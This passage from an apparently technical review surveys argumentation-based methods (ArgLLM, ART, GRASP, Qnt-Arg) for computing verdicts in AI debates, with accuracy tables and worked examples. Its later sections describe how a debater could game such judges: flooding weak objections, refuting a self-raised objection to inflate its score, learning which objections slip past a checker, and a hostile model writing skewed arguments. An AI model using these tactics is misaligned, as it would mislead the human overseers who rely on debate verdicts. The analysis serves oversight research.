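3. A program applies DF-QuAD, the revised version of QuAD, and the claim counts as true if its final strength exceeds 0.5.

DF-QuAD combines the attackers' strengths into one number, 1 − ∏(1 − σ(b)), where σ(b) is the strength of attacker b, and does the same for the supporters. If the attackers' number is larger, the claim loses a fraction of its base strength equal to the difference between the two numbers. If the supporters' number is larger, the claim moves that fraction of the way from its base strength to 1.

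One claim was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model rated the argument for it at 0.85 and the argument against it at 0.70, although the argument against it began "Without access to precise historical records", which gives little reason to disbelieve the claim. The claim's final score was 0.75, so it counted as true, even though the model answered "false" when asked directly.

The table averages the published accuracy figures over 22 combinations of model and dataset, using graphs with one argument on each side.

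| How the model decides | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers true or false directly | 67.3% |
| Reasons step by step first | 68.9% |
| States its confidence in the claim | 66.4% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at the model's confidence | 66.7% |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | 61.0% |

ArgLLM was no more accurate on average than asking the model directly. The arguments added almost nothing to the model's stated confidence, and when the verdict depended on the arguments alone, accuracy fell by about six points.

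ArgLLM does offer an explanation that a person can check and dispute. A model's step-by-step reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, whereas in ArgLLM the arguments and their ratings fully determine the verdict (though nothing explains the ratings). In one example, ArgLLM wrongly called a claim false. A user who spotted a fallacy in the attacking argument could lower its strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict to true. Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's score, and adding an argument against the claim never raises it.

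In a large graph, a user may not know which step to dispute. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) measures how sensitive the main claim's strength is to the weight of each attack or support, then adjusts the weights until the claim reaches a chosen strength. Its experiments use only synthetic graphs. A human overseer could use the method to decide which links to check first, but someone who wants the wrong verdict can use it equally well, so the overseer should have to justify each change.

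ArgLLM rates each argument separately, so its ratings may not be comparable. *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds contests in which a judge model compares every supporting argument with every attacking one. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, ART beat ArgLLM in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. However, Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate on all three datasets when it answered the question itself.

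### Ranking arguments by who attacks whom

*GRASP*, from May 2026, ranks the arguments in a debate without rating how good each one is. A judge model scores every ordered pair of arguments from 0 to 1 for how strongly the first attacks the second, which takes 380 scores for a debate of 20 arguments. A program then repeatedly updates each argument's strength until the values settle:

strength = (1 + 0.6 × defence) / (1 + attack)

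Here, an argument's attack is the sum, over its attackers, of each attacker's strength times its attack score. Its defence is a similar sum over the arguments that attack those attackers.

The researchers tested GRASP on machine-written debates about 50 policy motions. When six judge models ranked the arguments directly, two judges disagreed on average about the order of roughly a third of the argument pairs. With GRASP, they disagreed about fewer than a fifth. When the researchers instead explained the ranking criterion to the judges, disagreement rose to 47% in the turn-by-turn debates, close to what random rankings would produce.

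These debates have no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether GRASP is more accurate than asking a model directly. Agreement alone is weak evidence of quality, since judges would also agree perfectly if they ranked the arguments alphabetically. The researchers say GRASP measures neither truth nor persuasiveness, and its scores did not correlate with human ratings of how convincing the arguments were. GRASP's advantage is that a person can inspect and correct the individual attack scores behind a ranking.

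The judges' graphs also differed more than their rankings suggest. In one debate, some judges saw at least a slight attack in more than 95% of the ordered pairs of arguments, while others saw one in 50% to 65%. If each side makes ten of the 20 arguments, only 53% of the pairs join arguments from opposing sides, so the first group must have seen many attacks within a side. Grounded semantics requires a yes-or-no decision about each attack, so it could give different verdicts on these graphs.

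GRASP can also score a claim higher when an objection to it has been answered than when nobody has objected. With the researchers' settings, a claim that nobody attacks scores 1. If one argument attacks the claim and a second attacks the first, both at full strength, the claim scores 1.6/1.5, or about 1.07. A debater could therefore gain by raising a weak objection to its own case and refuting it.

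### Building the graph from what people said

The November 2026 study by Han and colleagues is closer to judging a debate because its graphs start from real exchanges. Its main method, Qnt-Arg, works in four steps:

1. For each speaker, a language model reads the transcript and writes an argument from that speaker's point of view, for or against a proposed outcome. It then writes one argument supporting and one attacking something in that first layer.
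2. The model separately rates whether each argument is valid and whether it really bears on its target.
3. A second model, built to score fixed options, estimates how likely the outcome is. Its estimate becomes the main claim's base strength.
4. A program applies DF-QuAD and accepts the outcome if the final strength is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested this on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about online debates, formal debates, US Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia deletion discussions.

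| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM | 64.6% |
| Language model, asked directly | 74.4% |
| Language model, given the Qnt-Arg graph and all its scores | 75.1% |
| Scoring model, asked directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg | 78.4% |
| Qnt-Arg, main claim starting at 0.5 | 74.8% |

Qnt-Arg improved on asking directly, but it answered just 31 more questions correctly than the scoring model. That lead came from cases where the scoring model was unsure. Where the scoring model was at least 80% confident, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33. Without the scoring model's estimate, Qnt-Arg did little better than the language model alone.

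A program applying DF-QuAD to the graph was right 3.3 percentage points more often than a language model that received the same graph, the ratings and the scoring model's estimate. This is some of the best evidence for having a program calculate the verdict instead of the judge.

Basing the arguments on the speakers also seems to help. Qnt-Arg scored 72.4%, nearly eight points more than ArgLLM, even when it used the same neutral starting strength and single combined rating for each argument. But the model may add its own reasons when it writes for a speaker, so the verdict can depend on an argument that nobody made in the debate.

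One debate was about allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, and the question was whether the side in favour won over more of the audience. The scoring model put the chance at 0.385. The graph includes two rebuttals to the effect that emotional anecdotes are weak evidence and unlikely to convert undecided voters. Including them raises the outcome's score from 0.492 to 0.526 and changes the verdict to a correct "yes", so a reader who doubts the verdict can see which two arguments to dispute.

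Most of the questions were about who won or whose mind changed, so an answer usually counted as correct if it predicted a human verdict, whether or not that verdict was right.

Han and colleagues also used grounded semantics to check facts against retrieved documents. One question was whether a very hot pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but the text of the same report attributed the hole to vomiting. The text had the higher credibility score, so it attacked the headline, and the model correctly answered "no". The language model sees labels showing which evidence the semantics accepts but still makes the decision, so its answer won't necessarily follow from the accepted evidence. On one dataset, giving the model these labels and the credibility scores raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3%, but giving it the labels alone lowered accuracy to 76.7%.

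### Errors move into the extraction

A computed verdict can't be better than its graph, and Sanayei and colleagues found that models recover graphs imperfectly even from short debates. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) explain that reading a text once isn't enough, because models tend to lose the overall structure and one text can have several reasonable graphs. Their system therefore works in stages. It lists the statements that matter, finds the main conclusion, and identifies which statements support or attack it. It then repeats this last step for each of those statements.

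Speakers leave premises unstated, and the system can add them. In the ferry debate, Alice's harbour log proves a departure only if the clerk recorded what happened and didn't just copy the timetable. Writing down that premise would give Bob a specific claim to attack. If a model adds a different premise, the graph may contain nothing for Bob's objection to attack.

An extractor must also identify what an objection attacks. If someone infers from a wet lawn that it rained, "the lawn isn't wet" denies the premise, while "the sprinkler ran overnight" accepts the premise but blocks the inference. Some semantics treat these attacks differently.

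The extractor's design can also settle a dispute before any semantics is applied. Pirozelli and colleagues' system doesn't allow cycles, so it can't represent two rival answers attacking each other. Grounded and preferred semantics then agree only because the extractor has removed the conflict.

### Worthless objections that nobody answers

Suppose Bob adds three remarks about the harbour log: clerks can be careless, ink fades in damp air, and the book has lost its cover. None is much reason to doubt the entry for 4 March. But if the extractor records all three as attacks and Alice has room to answer only two, the third has no attacker. Grounded semantics then accepts that remark and rejects the log, even if the remark is the one about the cover, which most human judges would dismiss.

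Bob can therefore win by raising more objections than Alice can answer. This resembles the stalling tactic in Kovařík and Carey's model, except that the objections here don't have to be relevant, as long as the extractor counts them.

Gradual semantics reduce the damage from each objection but let the damage add up. Under DF-QuAD, ten attacks of strength 0.1 have a combined strength of 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.65, which would lower an otherwise unsupported claim from 0.5 to about 0.17. In GRASP, ten unanswered attacks with scores of 0.1 do as much harm as one with a score of 1. Under DF-QuAD, adding an argument against a claim also never raises the claim's score. This property lets a user contest a verdict, but it also means Bob risks nothing by flooding the judge with objections.

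One remedy is to check each attack before adding it to the graph. Han and colleagues provide some support for this, since accuracy fell by 1.7 points when they stopped rating arguments and their links separately. But grounded semantics would require an extremely reliable checker. If the checker lets through 5% of worthless objections and its errors are independent, Bob has a 64% chance of getting at least one of 20 past it. To keep that chance to 5%, the checker could let through only about one in 400. A debater trained against the checker would also learn which objections get past it.

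Another option is to weight the arguments. A system could ignore every attack below a certain strength, such as 0.2. This would remove all ten of the weak attacks above, but only if the system recognised them as weak. The attack on the Kepler claim would have been well above the threshold. The contests in ART offer partial protection, because the contest scores of all the arguments about a claim must add up to 1, so ten feeble objections would have to share that total. However, ART mixes these scores with ordinary ratings, which can still accumulate, and Wadhwa and colleagues always gave both sides the same number of arguments.

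The simplest remedy is to limit how many objections each side may raise. Under grounded semantics, this hurts an honest critic little, because one sound objection is enough if the other side can't answer it. It hurts more when the truth depends on many small pieces of evidence. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's words in training, but their verdict came from a model that read the debate, not from a program that computed it from a graph.

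None of these remedies appears to have been tested with two opposing debaters whose reward depended on the computed verdict. In ArgLLM, ART and GRASP's turn-by-turn debates, one model writes both sides. The speakers in the debates used by Han and colleagues did oppose each other, but they were trying to persuade people rather than influence a computed verdict. In the nearest test, *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) found that ArgLLM's accuracy fell by roughly 25 points when a hostile model wrote the arguments, even though an honest model rated them. The hostile model wrote a strong case for the wrong side and a weak one for the right side. In a debate, the right side would have its own advocate, but that debater would still need enough room to answer every objection the extractor counted.
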